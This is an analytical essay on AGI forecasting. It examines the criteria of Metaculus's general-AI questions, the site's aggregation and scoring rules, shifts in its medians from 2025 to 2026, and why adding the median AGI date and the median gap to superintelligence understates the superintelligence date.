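Language models have become much better at operating robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes trials in which the AI company Anthropic tested its models on a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all by itself, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 finished all but one by itself in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. But the trials are weak evidence of how soon an AI will pass the Ferrari test, because directing a walking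 robot requires much less manual dexterity than fitting small parts together.

The third test measures breadth of knowledge with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. A system needs an average of 90% and, in the wording that Manifold copied, at least 75% in every subject. The minimum prevents a system from passing on a good average while doing very badly in one subject. However, a system that knew the material perfectly could fail if one subject had enough errors in its answer key.

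For the fourth test, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. The score is "top-1 strict accuracy", which means the system submits one program per problem and the program must pass every check. A system that solves each problem half the time would score 50% under this rule, but 99.9% if it could submit ten independent attempts per problem and keep the best.

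A summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki places the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 closest to passing the language and reasoning tests, and well behind on robotics and coding. The coding assessment is out of date. The headline of the issue in which Clark describes the robot trials refers to AI systems completing week-long programming tasks, which are far longer than the job-interview exercises in the coding test. Still, the criterion requires a score on this particular benchmark, and developers have little reason to publish results on tests that have become too easy for their models.

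### One system, described in public

Both sets of rules require a "single unified software system" to pass every test. "Unified" means integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game. In question 5121, it should also be able to identify the parts as it assembles the car. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one of the tests, and not to add a test of introspection.

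Mollick's count does not meet this requirement, because he credits three tests to three different models. A later model could presumably pass all three, but someone would have to show it. The requirement will be harder to apply to the robot, because if a language model reads the instructions and a separately trained controller moves the arm, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is one system.

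A direct demonstration can settle either question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system could pass. For question 3479, the author and two AI experts he chooses vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. For question 5121, such a committee can also resolve the question, and whichever of the three comes first counts.

Both questions use the date when the system and its capabilities are first described publicly, in a talk, press release, paper or other report. A company that keeps its system secret could therefore delay this date substantially. A commenter under *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that GPT-4 spent six months in fine-tuning and testing before its release.

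The rule can also produce a date earlier than the decisive test. Suppose a company announces a model in 2027 and describes what it can do, but nobody runs the Turing test until 2029. Since the rules refer to a system "subsequently judged" to qualify, Metaculus could defend 2027 as the answer. It could also choose 2029, arguing that nobody had described the relevant capability before then. This choice could put a forecaster who correctly predicted the technology off by two years.

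### The date of the last criterion

An event defined by several criteria happens only when a system meets the last of them. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates for the four criteria, the probability of the whole event by date t is

F(t) = P(T₁ ≤ t and T₂ ≤ t and T₃ ≤ t and T₄ ≤ t)

The probability that all four criteria are met by a given date can never be higher than the probability of the least likely one, and it can be much lower. Suppose each criterion has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance that all are met by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they are always met or missed together, it is 80%. The lowest possible figure is 20%, which applies when no two criteria can fail together, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

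Adding two more invented dates shows what this does to a median:

| | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion by itself | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| All four, if independent | 6% | 41% | 66% |
| All four, if they always occur together | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Each criterion has a median date of 2028. If the criteria are independent, however, the chance that all four have been met reaches 50% only when each has about an 84% chance of having been met, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. That happens in late 2030. A forecaster who estimates a median date for each criterion and reports the latest of the four would therefore be almost three years too early.

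The single-system rule can add a further delay, because four different systems might each pass one test before any system passes them all.

Real criteria fall somewhere between these extremes. Better general models help with conversation, exams and programming at once, so the dates for meeting those criteria are correlated. Robotics depends partly on hardware and on different training data, so it could lag behind the rest. If three criteria are nearly certain to be met by some date and the fourth has a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four is also about 50%, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the fourth.

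Metaculus forecasts from late 2025 show a gap of this kind. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020) asks about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing in time. Forecasters on question 5121 gave a 25% chance of resolution by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033, which by straight-line interpolation gives about 32% by the start of 2030. If the two Turing tests were equally hard, a machine that had passed would have only about a 37% chance of also meeting the other three criteria by then (0.32/0.85). The 37% is only a rough illustration, because the tests differ and different people answered the two questions.

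Question 3479 had a similar gap. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, and in late 2025 its median was April 2026. Question 3479 allows 100 hours, but its median at the time was October 2027. At least some forecasters must have expected something other than the speed of learning Atari games to delay question 3479.

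### How a question can resolve late or wrongly

A criterion can delay resolution for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and the Loebner Prize is the clearest case. Its organisers last held it in 2019, in a very different format without judges, so nobody can now win a silver medal. A user opened Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) in September 2021. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, most likely because the contest no longer existed.

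Question 3479 is safer because it requires only a test of the same type. But someone still has to organise one, find informed judges and human participants, and persuade Metaculus that the format is close enough. For question 5121, they would also need a robot and a model car. AI companies gain little from organising these tests, and a system could have the necessary abilities for months or years before anyone tests them together.

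The usual assistants would also do badly in a Turing test, however capable they became, because companies train them not to pass as human. They say that they are AI systems when asked, and they refuse certain requests in a recognisable way, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A developer could train a version without these habits, and fine-tuning might also stop it from knowing facts that few people know, such as the exact population of Norway. Neither question resolves until someone has built such a version or a developer has credibly said that its existing system can pass.

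The LessWrong post notes that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose a Loebner final by chance. If nobody can tell the bot from a human, each of the four judges has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. The bot then has an 11/16 chance, or 69%, of fooling at least two judges and winning the silver medal. A much worse bot, which fools each judge only a quarter of the time, still has a 26% chance of silver. One contest with four judges therefore can't distinguish the two bots very well.

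This is presumably why question 3479 requires a system to pass "reliably", although the rules do not say how often it must pass. Question 5121 accepts a single success, so a weak bot could pass by luck. If several teams ran five small tests of this kind between them, the weaker bot would have about a 78% chance of passing at least one. Metaculus administrators could reject a test with so few judges as badly designed, so the question's resolution would depend heavily on how strict they are.

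Developers could also cause a question to resolve too early. A company might state confidently that its system could assemble the Ferrari. Metaculus would have to decide whether the claim was credible without seeing the assembled car.

After the first Loebner competition, Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Under Question 3479, general AI nevertheless does not count as having arrived until a system passes such a contest.

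Forecasters may not have taken these obstacles seriously enough. In May 2023 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria of question 3479 by July 2024. The LessWrong post called this hard to imagine because of the Turing test, and the question was still open in late 2025. A missed 25% forecast is weak evidence of a mistake, but critics have also suspected that some people forecast their own idea of AGI and pay little attention to the rules. If so, an awkward criterion would affect the median less than it should.

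### Too strict and too weak

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes two opposite criticisms of question 5121, one of which is that the robotics requirement makes its definition too strict. An AI that could do remote jobs or help with scientific research might arrive before one that can assemble a model car, and it would matter enormously even without physical skills. The adversarial Turing test raises the same problem, because it requires an AI to imitate a person for two hours, including the person's ignorance and slowness, and an excellent automated researcher would have no use for that skill.

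80,000 Hours also finds the definition too weak, since none of the tests requires long-term projects or new scientific ideas. MMLU questions take seconds, interview problems take perhaps an hour, and the Turing test takes two hours. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the question's author would not want to call the first qualifying system AGI. The author was worried that it might be a rigid model that could not develop new capabilities for itself.

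Both criticisms can be right, because some systems that deserve to be called general would fail the tests, while others might pass without being general. Moving the Metaculus date a few years in one direction therefore can't turn it into a date for automated office work.

By late 2026 the first criticism seems more important than the second, which is that a system could pass the tests before it can handle long projects. AI systems are already completing programming tasks that take people a week, but no comparable result exists for assembling the model Ferrari. Long projects may well become routine for AI before any system satisfies question 5121. In that case the lack of a long-project requirement would hardly affect the date, while the robotics and Turing test requirements would delay it considerably.

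The argument for such criteria is that looser ones are worse, because nobody could score a forecast against a dispute like the one that followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Live Science, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may later look back on the model as the beginning of AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". It then criticises Marcus for relying on ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

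Leaving the decision to experts does not solve the problem either. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its event from question 3479 but made the outcome depend on agreement among industry experts. One trader refused to bet further on those terms because he considered such experts biased. Many work for companies that benefit from announcing AGI, and others have spent years publicly saying it is far away.

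Because the questions specify tests, Brockman's and Huang's remarks do not resolve them. Neither man claimed that Astra had assembled a model car or fooled judges for two hours. The tests still require some judgement, because they use phrases such as "sufficiently similar" and "well-designed". But a dispute about whether another model kit is equivalent to the Ferrari is much narrower than one about what general intelligence is, and people can settle it even if they disagree completely about general intelligence.

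## How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one date

In July 2026, Metaculus's combined forecast, which the site calls the community prediction, gave October 2032 as the date for general AI. About 1,900 people had forecast on that question, and perhaps none of them had October 2032 as their own median. Each Metaculus forecaster draws a whole probability curve, rather than supplying three numbers as AI Impacts' respondents do, and can redraw it until the question closes.

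### From sliders to a community curve

To forecast a date, a user moves sliders under a graph. One slider sets the peak of a probability curve, and others change its shape. Metaculus builds the curve from logistic distributions, which look much like bell curves, and lets the user combine up to five with different weights. Someone who thinks AI will either succeed within three years or stall for decades can therefore draw a curve with two peaks. A table below the sliders shows the user's median and quartiles beside the community's. The community median is the date people usually quote.

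To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person. It numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each one a weight proportional to

w(n) = e^√n

This favours recent forecasts very strongly. If all 1,900 forecasts are still active, the newest 60 carry about half of the total weight and the newest 190 carry about 90%, so most of the 1,900 have almost no influence on the date. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that roughly √N people have to forecast or update before a prediction by N people changes substantially, which here means about 44.

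Metaculus weights each forecast by its place in the order of submission, not by its age. If nobody submitted a forecast for six months, the newest ones would be six months old and still get full weight.

Metaculus is less clear about how it combines the weighted curves. Its general FAQ and *Scores FAQ* both describe the community prediction as a median that favours recent forecasts. But the general FAQ also mentions "a median or a weighted aggregate", depending on the question, and in an older description of the rule, the individual forecasts form one weighted distribution. Metaculus probably takes a median of the probabilities on yes-or-no questions and averages the curves on date questions.

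The three invented forecasters from the first section show why the choice matters. A expects the event soon, B has a median of 2040, and C doubts that it will come this century. If C forecast first and A last, A gets 45% of the weight, B 33% and C 22%, and the averaged curve reaches 50% in about 2037. If A forecast first and C last, the curve reaches 50% in about 2063, although nobody's forecast has changed. A weighted median of their three dates would be 2040 in both cases. With 1,900 people, the order of any two hardly matters, but the date could still move considerably if many enthusiasts or doubters forecast at around the same time.

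The community prediction gives no extra weight to people with good track records. Metaculus used to calculate a second forecast that did, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second forecast had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Ignoring track records therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

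### Beyond the last date on the scale

Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has a median forecast of July 2032 in a copy stored on 9 August 2025. The quartiles are November 2027 and December 2041, and 1.4% of the probability falls after 2199. Because the question has an open upper bound, forecasters can assign probability beyond the end of the scale but cannot divide it among particular dates. The 1.4% therefore covers both arrival in, for example, 2250 and no arrival at all.

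Excluding the 1.4% chance that general AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2199 would move the August 2025 median only about seven weeks earlier, by straight-line interpolation. The figure is more interesting as a sign of forecasters' confidence, since it implies a 98.6% chance that a single system will have passed all four tests, including assembling the model Ferrari, before 2200.

Metaculus later seems to have shortened the scale. In August 2025, question 5121 was due to close on 24 December 2199. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, has a chart that runs from 2020 to 2079. This suggests a new end date around the start of 2080, although the chart might leave out the following century because the forecasts gave it little probability.

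If the end date did change, the remainder now includes everything after 2079, so it should be larger even if nobody's views have changed. The August 2025 copy gives 25% after 2041 and 1.4% after 2199. If the tail shrinks as a power of the waiting time, those two figures imply about 6% after 2079. A reader who overlooked the different end dates would take the rise from 1.4% to 6% to mean that doubts about general AI had quadrupled.

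Shortening the scale would not move the median of the existing curves, which lies decades before either end date, but it might influence new curves. The surveys in the second section gave different dates depending on which years or probabilities the researchers supplied, and a scale that stops at 2080 could likewise make 2150 look like an odd answer. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the community's upper quartile moved four years earlier, from June 2045 to June 2041, while the median moved only four months earlier. The shorter scale may have contributed to this, but so may a change of opinion about the slower scenarios.

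### Scores for an event decades away

Metaculus scores a date forecast by taking the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date the event happens. Doubling that height adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score before Metaculus rescales it. Metaculus also adds a thin uniform layer to every curve, which prevents extreme penalties by ensuring that no date on the scale has zero probability. If the event falls beyond the open bound of the scale, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster put there, as in a yes-or-no question.

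This rule is "proper", which means forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they really believe. But Metaculus also averages the score over the time from the question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero.

On question 5121, these zeros cover most of the period being averaged. If general AI arrives in July 2032, someone who forecast from the opening in August 2020 would have scores for about 12 of the 179 years. The best possible score for a date question is 183 on Metaculus' main scale, where a flat curve earns zero, and averaging would reduce it to about 12. If the end date were 2080, the 12 years would be part of a 59-year period, and the maximum would be about 37.

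Metaculus counts the zeros to remove an incentive to exaggerate. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as "yes", so without the zeros, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts towards the deadline. But the zeros also leave little reward for careful work on a question like 5121. Forecasters who spend an hour on a question that closes next month earn points much sooner, and probably more of them.

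### Who forecasts, and for how long

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, and the community prediction excludes bots by default. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists what motivates its forecasters: yearly leaderboards, medals, tournaments with cash prizes, and the wish to be right, to learn and to have fun. On a question that stays open for decades, most of these rewards are far away. The people who forecast on it anyway are presumably unusually interested in AI and might expect superintelligent AI sooner than other people do, though people who find such early dates absurd also have a reason to take part.

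Metaculus has no list of the people who could have forecast but chose not to, so outsiders can't measure the bias from self-selection by comparing them with those who did. AI Impacts could compare the researchers who answered its survey with those who did not.

Metaculus has evidence that its community forecasts well in general. In Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest, the community prediction did better than 99.5% of participants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. Events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. However, this record consists of questions that have already resolved, and a group can forecast elections a few months ahead very well without knowing much about the 2030s.

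The forecasts are also not independent. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers do not influence later ones, and then displays it unless a user chooses to hide it. Metaculus acknowledges that people can get decent scores by copying the displayed forecast. A copied forecast at the top of the order carries as much weight as an original one, so copying can help keep the displayed date where it is.

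Different people also forecast on different questions. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this can make community predictions about the same topic fairly inconsistent. The gap between the community's dates for weakly general AI and general AI may therefore differ from the gap that any single forecaster expects.

Old forecasts can remain in the calculation for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. That is about 18 years for a question open from 2020 to 2199, and it would be about six if the question ended in 2080. The weighting reduces the influence of old forecasts, however. With 1,900 forecasts, the oldest has less than a billionth of a billionth of the newest one's weight.

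Users who still agree with their old forecast can "reaffirm" it, which moves it to the top of the order. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which introduced the feature, said this should make the combined forecasts more accurate. Reaffirming also gives a handful of users a great deal of influence on a question that few others revisit.

### The two medians since January 2025

The table gives the medians from dated copies of the pages, with the time from the storage date to the median.

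| Copy stored | Weakly general AI | Wait | General AI | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 22 months | – | – | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 years | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | – | July 2032 | 6.9 years | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | – | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7.6 years | Metaculus |
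| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | 24 months | – | – | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 years | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 6.5 years | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6.7 years | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 6.2 years | Metaculus |

A stored copy can show figures that are older than the date it was stored. The chart in the February 2026 copy runs to the day before storage, but nothing in the other copies shows how recent their figures are.

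The date for general AI moved seven months earlier in the 17 days between the February and March 2026 copies. By June it had moved later by five months. Changes of a few months are therefore weak evidence of what forecasters think. The 27-month shift between February and August 2025 is much too large to dismiss this way.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has a longer history of moving later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. The question was still open in July 2026, but missing one median is only a minor failure.

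### Two years away for eighteen months

The median date for weakly general AI moved about 16 months later in the 11 months between the copies of 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026. Since January 2025, though, the expected wait has stayed at around two years.

The passage of time can explain much of this. When a date passes without the event, a consistent forecaster removes the probability they had placed before that date and scales up the rest, which moves the median later. In January 2025 the community gave a 25% chance by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. By straight-line interpolation, about 42% of the probability lay before 26 July 2026. Half of the remaining 58% is 29%, so the new median is the date when the old curve reached 71% (42% plus 29%), in spring 2029.

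The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, about eight months earlier than that. The forecast moved later even though people may have become more optimistic about the time remaining. The eight-month difference is weak evidence of optimism, however, because updating the group's curve as a whole reduces the influence of those who expected the event early, whereas forecasters who each update their own curve keep their weight.

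The median moved six months later between 31 August and 30 October 2025, and by the same calculation, the passage of time accounts for only two or three of those months. The median date for general AI also moved later, by 11 months, between 9 August and 30 October. A shared cause seems likely, such as lower expectations of AI progress or an influx of more sceptical forecasters.

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved ten months later and the date for general AI moved eight months earlier. If forecasters had come to expect slower progress, both dates should have moved later. The passage of time affects the nearer date more, because each month without the event removes a larger share of its probability. The date for weakly general AI also moved by about as much time as had passed, which fits a simple delay.

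Doubts about the criteria could have a similar effect. Perhaps forecasters increasingly thought that AI could pass the tests for weakly general AI but that nobody would organise a suitable Turing test. Those who still expected a quick resolution would then give early dates, and the others much later ones. The quartiles moved roughly this way between January 2025 and June 2026. The lower quartile went from seven months away to five, and the upper one from 4.7 years away to 5.7. But the lower quartile would also move closer if forecasters had left old curves in place, with probability on dates already past.

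Changes in who is forecasting are the hardest explanation to rule out. Question 5121 had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,741 in August. If the 242 newcomers had all forecast after everyone else, they would have held about 95% of the weight, and the 27-month shift could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Existing forecasters also update their forecasts, so the newcomers' share was surely smaller, but the copies don't show by how much.

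A change in the site's rules is a less likely cause of that shift. Metaculus announced "important updates" to automatic withdrawal on 18 June 2025, between the dates of the two copies. But under the default rule, a forecast on question 5121 would expire only about 18 years after its last update, so withdrawals should hardly have affected the question's median.

Distinguishing changes in opinion from changes in who participates would require following the same people's curves over time, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 49 repeat respondents. Metaculus could test for doubts about the criteria by asking forecasters when AI will be able to pass the four tests and, separately, when the question will resolve.

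The latest copy found so far is from 26 July 2026, so the table ends before GPT-6 Astra's results in September and before November, when other forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. It can't show whether the Metaculus community did the same.

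## How a date for superintelligence is built from a gap after AGI

Both Metaculus dates are for some kind of general AI. A reader can get a date for superintelligence from the site by combining its forecast of when weakly general AI will arrive with its forecast of how many months later superintelligence will follow. Forecasters often estimate this gap separately because an intelligence explosion could make it very short.

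### Müller and Bostrom's two questions

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that already had this form. They asked when HLMI would exist, using their easier definition (machines that can do most professions at the level of a typical human). They then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to say how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years after that. They report no question of this kind from the four earlier polls they reviewed.

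They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses, counting twice anyone who belonged to two groups. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years | Sum of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 2072 |
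| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 2055 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 2077 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 2080 |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 2059 |

The last column adds each group's median date for HLMI to the number of years after HLMI at which the chance of superintelligence reaches 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the group's two probabilities. Müller and Bostrom did not calculate these dates. They wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, which is true of the combined answers but not really of the most-cited researchers, who gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years.

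The combined figures depend heavily on people who attended the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the responses and were committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. About two thirds of all responses came from attendees of conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited researchers are a less self-selected group, though only 29 of the 100 answered. Respondents also disagreed widely. The average chance they gave of superintelligence within 30 years was 62%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so individual answers must have covered most of the scale.

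### Two end points on Metaculus

In Metaculus question 9062, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), forecasters estimate the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the community median was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters.

Vasco Grilo, an Effective Altruism Forum user, based a bet on this question and quoted its definition of superintelligence in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (Grilo, 2025). Under that definition, a superintelligent AI can do any task that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in the relevant field. The examples include professional sport, cooking and serving food, psychotherapy, Nobel-level science and the design of new AI. The AI may build other systems to do the work, so the robot that beats professional footballers does not also have to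 perform brain surgery. An AI that lacks a skill still qualifies if it could acquire that skill in less than seven days with ordinary access to the internet and computing power.

This end point is broader than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it omits the qualifier "virtually" and includes physical work. But it requires a smaller margin, since an AI that only equals the best human at everything would count for casens, while Bostrom's superintelligence must greatly exceed human performance. It is also broader than the end point in the 2012–13 survey, which covered only "most professions".

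Barnett's older Metaculus question, number 4123, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, has the same starting point but a narrower endpoint, the first superintelligent "oracle". An oracle is usually an AI system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, by Pablo, traces the idea to Bostrom. The median in October 2025 was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than for casens' question, which makes sense because an oracle doesn't need robots. On Haifisch's separate Metaculus question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence*, the community in autumn 2024 gave a 77% chance that the oracle would come first.

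The slower scenarios do not fit this order. In late October 2025, the upper quartile on Metaculus was 159 months for the oracle but only 135 months for general superintelligence. If a system that can do every human task can also answer questions, an oracle should never take longer. Perhaps some forecasters took "only answers questions" literally and reasoned that nobody would bother to build an oracle after building something more capable. The gap may also be noise. The upper quartile for the oracle was 98 months early in 2025 and rose to 159 while the number of forecasters went from 233 to 240 and the median moved by about three months. With this few forecasters, the late tail depends on very few people.

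The simplest way to get a date is to add the median gap to the median date for AGI. In October 2025 the community's median for weakly general AI was 27 September 2027, and adding the median gap of 32.6 months gives mid-June 2030. The same calculation for an oracle gives August 2029.

| Copy of the questions | Median for weakly general AI | Median gap to superintelligence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
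| September 2024 | 13 April 2028 | 48 months | April 2032 |
| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | 42.2 months | April 2031 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 32.6 months | June 2030 |

The date for weakly general AI hardly changed between the last two copies, so nearly all of the ten-month difference in the sum comes from the gap. The passage of time can't explain the change in the gap, because the gap is a duration that has not started yet. Forecasters had come to expect a faster transition, or new forecasters who expected a faster one had joined. The question had 283 participants in November 2024 and 332 in October 2025.

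### Why the medians do not add

Mid-June 2030 is not the community's median for superintelligence, even if every number used to calculate it is right, because the medians do not add up to the median of the total. The same is true of the two development stages in the first section.

The exponential distribution shows this with little algebra. It describes a wait for something that is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long one has already waited. If the mean wait is 1 year, the median is ln 2, or about 0.69 years. Now suppose that a second wait of the same kind begins when the first one ends, and that its length is independent of the first. The chance that both are over by time t is

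F(t) = 1 − (1 + t) · e^(−t)

This probability reaches 50% at t = 1.68. The two medians add up to only 1.39, when the probability is about 40%. The mean of the total, however, does equal the sum of the two means, which is exactly 2.

Adding the two medians underestimates the median total wait because each wait has a long late tail. A wait can be at most 0.69 years shorter than its median, but it can be longer by any amount. When one wait is shorter than its median and the other is longer, the longer one tends to be further from its median. If both distributions were symmetric, these differences would balance and the medians would add up to the median total. They would also do so if the length of one wait were known for certain.

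Metaculus forecasts of the gap are strongly skewed toward high values. In November 2024, casens' question had a median of 42 months and quartiles of 12 and 142 months. Forecasters gave a 10.7% probability to a gap of more than 600 months (50 years), which alone contributes at least 64 months to the mean. The mean is at least 98 months, more than twice the median, even if the rest of the probability is counted at the lowest value its quarter of the distribution allows. By July 2025 the median had fallen to 29.9 months, but the probability of a gap longer than 50 years had risen slightly to 12.1%.

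By straight-line interpolation, the November 2024 Metaculus curve gives about an 82% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of weakly general AI, fairly similar to the 75% that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for the 30 years after HLMI. Within two years, the chances are about 35% on Metaculus and 10% in the survey. The Metaculus gap also starts from a much lower level of AI and ends with more demanding criteria, so the definitions alone should make it longer. The 2024 forecasters must therefore have expected AI to improve far faster than the experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 did.

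The quartiles from late October 2025 limit how far off the June 2030 date could be. They were 9 April 2026 and May 2031 for weakly general AI, and 9.5 and 135 months for the gap. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrives after its median date and the gap is longer than its median, which would put superintelligence after June 2030. There is also a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrives earlier and the gap is shorter, which would put superintelligence before June 2030.

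In the remaining 50% of cases, either weakly general AI arrives early and the gap is long, or it arrives late and the gap is short. Superintelligence misses June 2030 in half of these, because weakly general AI arrives only after May 2031 or the gap lasts more than eleven years. That leaves another 25% of cases in which it might arrive in time. The probability of superintelligence by mid-June 2030 is therefore at most 50%, and would be that high only if it arrived in time in all of those cases. Linear interpolation between the quartiles gives about 33%.

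The actual median has to be later. It falls between 2033 and early 2035, depending on how one draws the curves between and beyond the quartiles. Assuming the AGI date and the gap after it are independent, adding their medians made superintelligence look at least three years closer than the forecasts implied.

This also affects an old complaint about Metaculus. The site once expected general AI in 2038, 11 years after weakly general AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. In the comments on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one reader could not see why the first gap was so much longer, and another called it an inconsistency that people had pointed out at least twice before. A superintelligence that can do anything the best humans can do should be able to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test, as the general AI question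 requires, so it can hardly arrive long before general AI.

The October 2025 figures seem to have the same fault, with general AI in June 2033 and superintelligence three years earlier. But most of this conflict disappears when the superintelligence date is calculated as a proper median, which is 2033 to 2035, about the same time as general AI or somewhat later. The older figures are harder to defend because half of the probability was on a gap of ten months or less, and general AI has to arrive within that gap, apart from any delay in testing it.

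### When the gap depends on the arrival date

The assumption that the two waits are independent matters about as much as the shape of the curves. The exponential waits illustrate the size of its effect. "Together" here means that a long first wait always goes with an equally long second one, and "opposed" means that the longest first waits go with the shortest second ones.

| Relation between the two waits | Lower quartile of the total | Median | Upper quartile |
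|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.58 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Independent | 0.96 | 1.68 | 2.69 |
| Opposed | 1.45 | 1.67 | 2.21 |

If a longer wait for AGI always comes with a longer gap after it, the naive sum of the medians is correct, and the quartiles can be added too. For the October 2025 forecasts, this would give a median of June 2030, a lower quartile of January 2027 and an upper quartile of August 2042. A weaker link in the same direction would usually put the median between June 2030 and the date under independence. If longer waits for AGI come with shorter gaps instead, the median hardly changes in this example, but the total is much less uncertain because a delay in one is partly offset by the other.

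A shorter wait for general AI probably means a shorter wait from there to superintelligence. If current methods are enough for general AI by 2027, they are more likely to be enough for superintelligence soon afterwards. An obstacle that delays general AI until 2040 may well slow later progress too. Money and computing power also affect both waits.

The argument in the other direction is that AI developers will have more computing power if AGI comes late. They could then run many more copies of it, or much larger versions, from the first day, and superintelligence might follow quickly. I find the argument from shared causes more convincing for capabilities, but I can't tell from either argument how strong the dependence is. Forecasters with explicit models of takeoff, the passage from AGI to superintelligence, can at least include such links.

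Disagreement between forecasters also links the date of AGI to the length of the gap. Someone who expects weakly general AI next year probably also expects superintelligence to follow quickly, and a sceptic about one is likely to be sceptical about the other. Even if each person treats the date and the gap as independent, the combined forecast should link them, because an early AGI would be a reason to trust the people who predicted it, including their forecasts of the gap. Metaculus loses this information because it collects probability curves for the date and the gap on separate pages and combines each set separately. About 1,700 people forecast the date and 332 forecast the gap.

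Müller and Bostrom could have calculated a superintelligence date for each respondent and then taken the median of those dates, because every respondent answered both of their questions. They instead published the median for each question, so the sums in the survey table have the same weakness as the June 2030 date.

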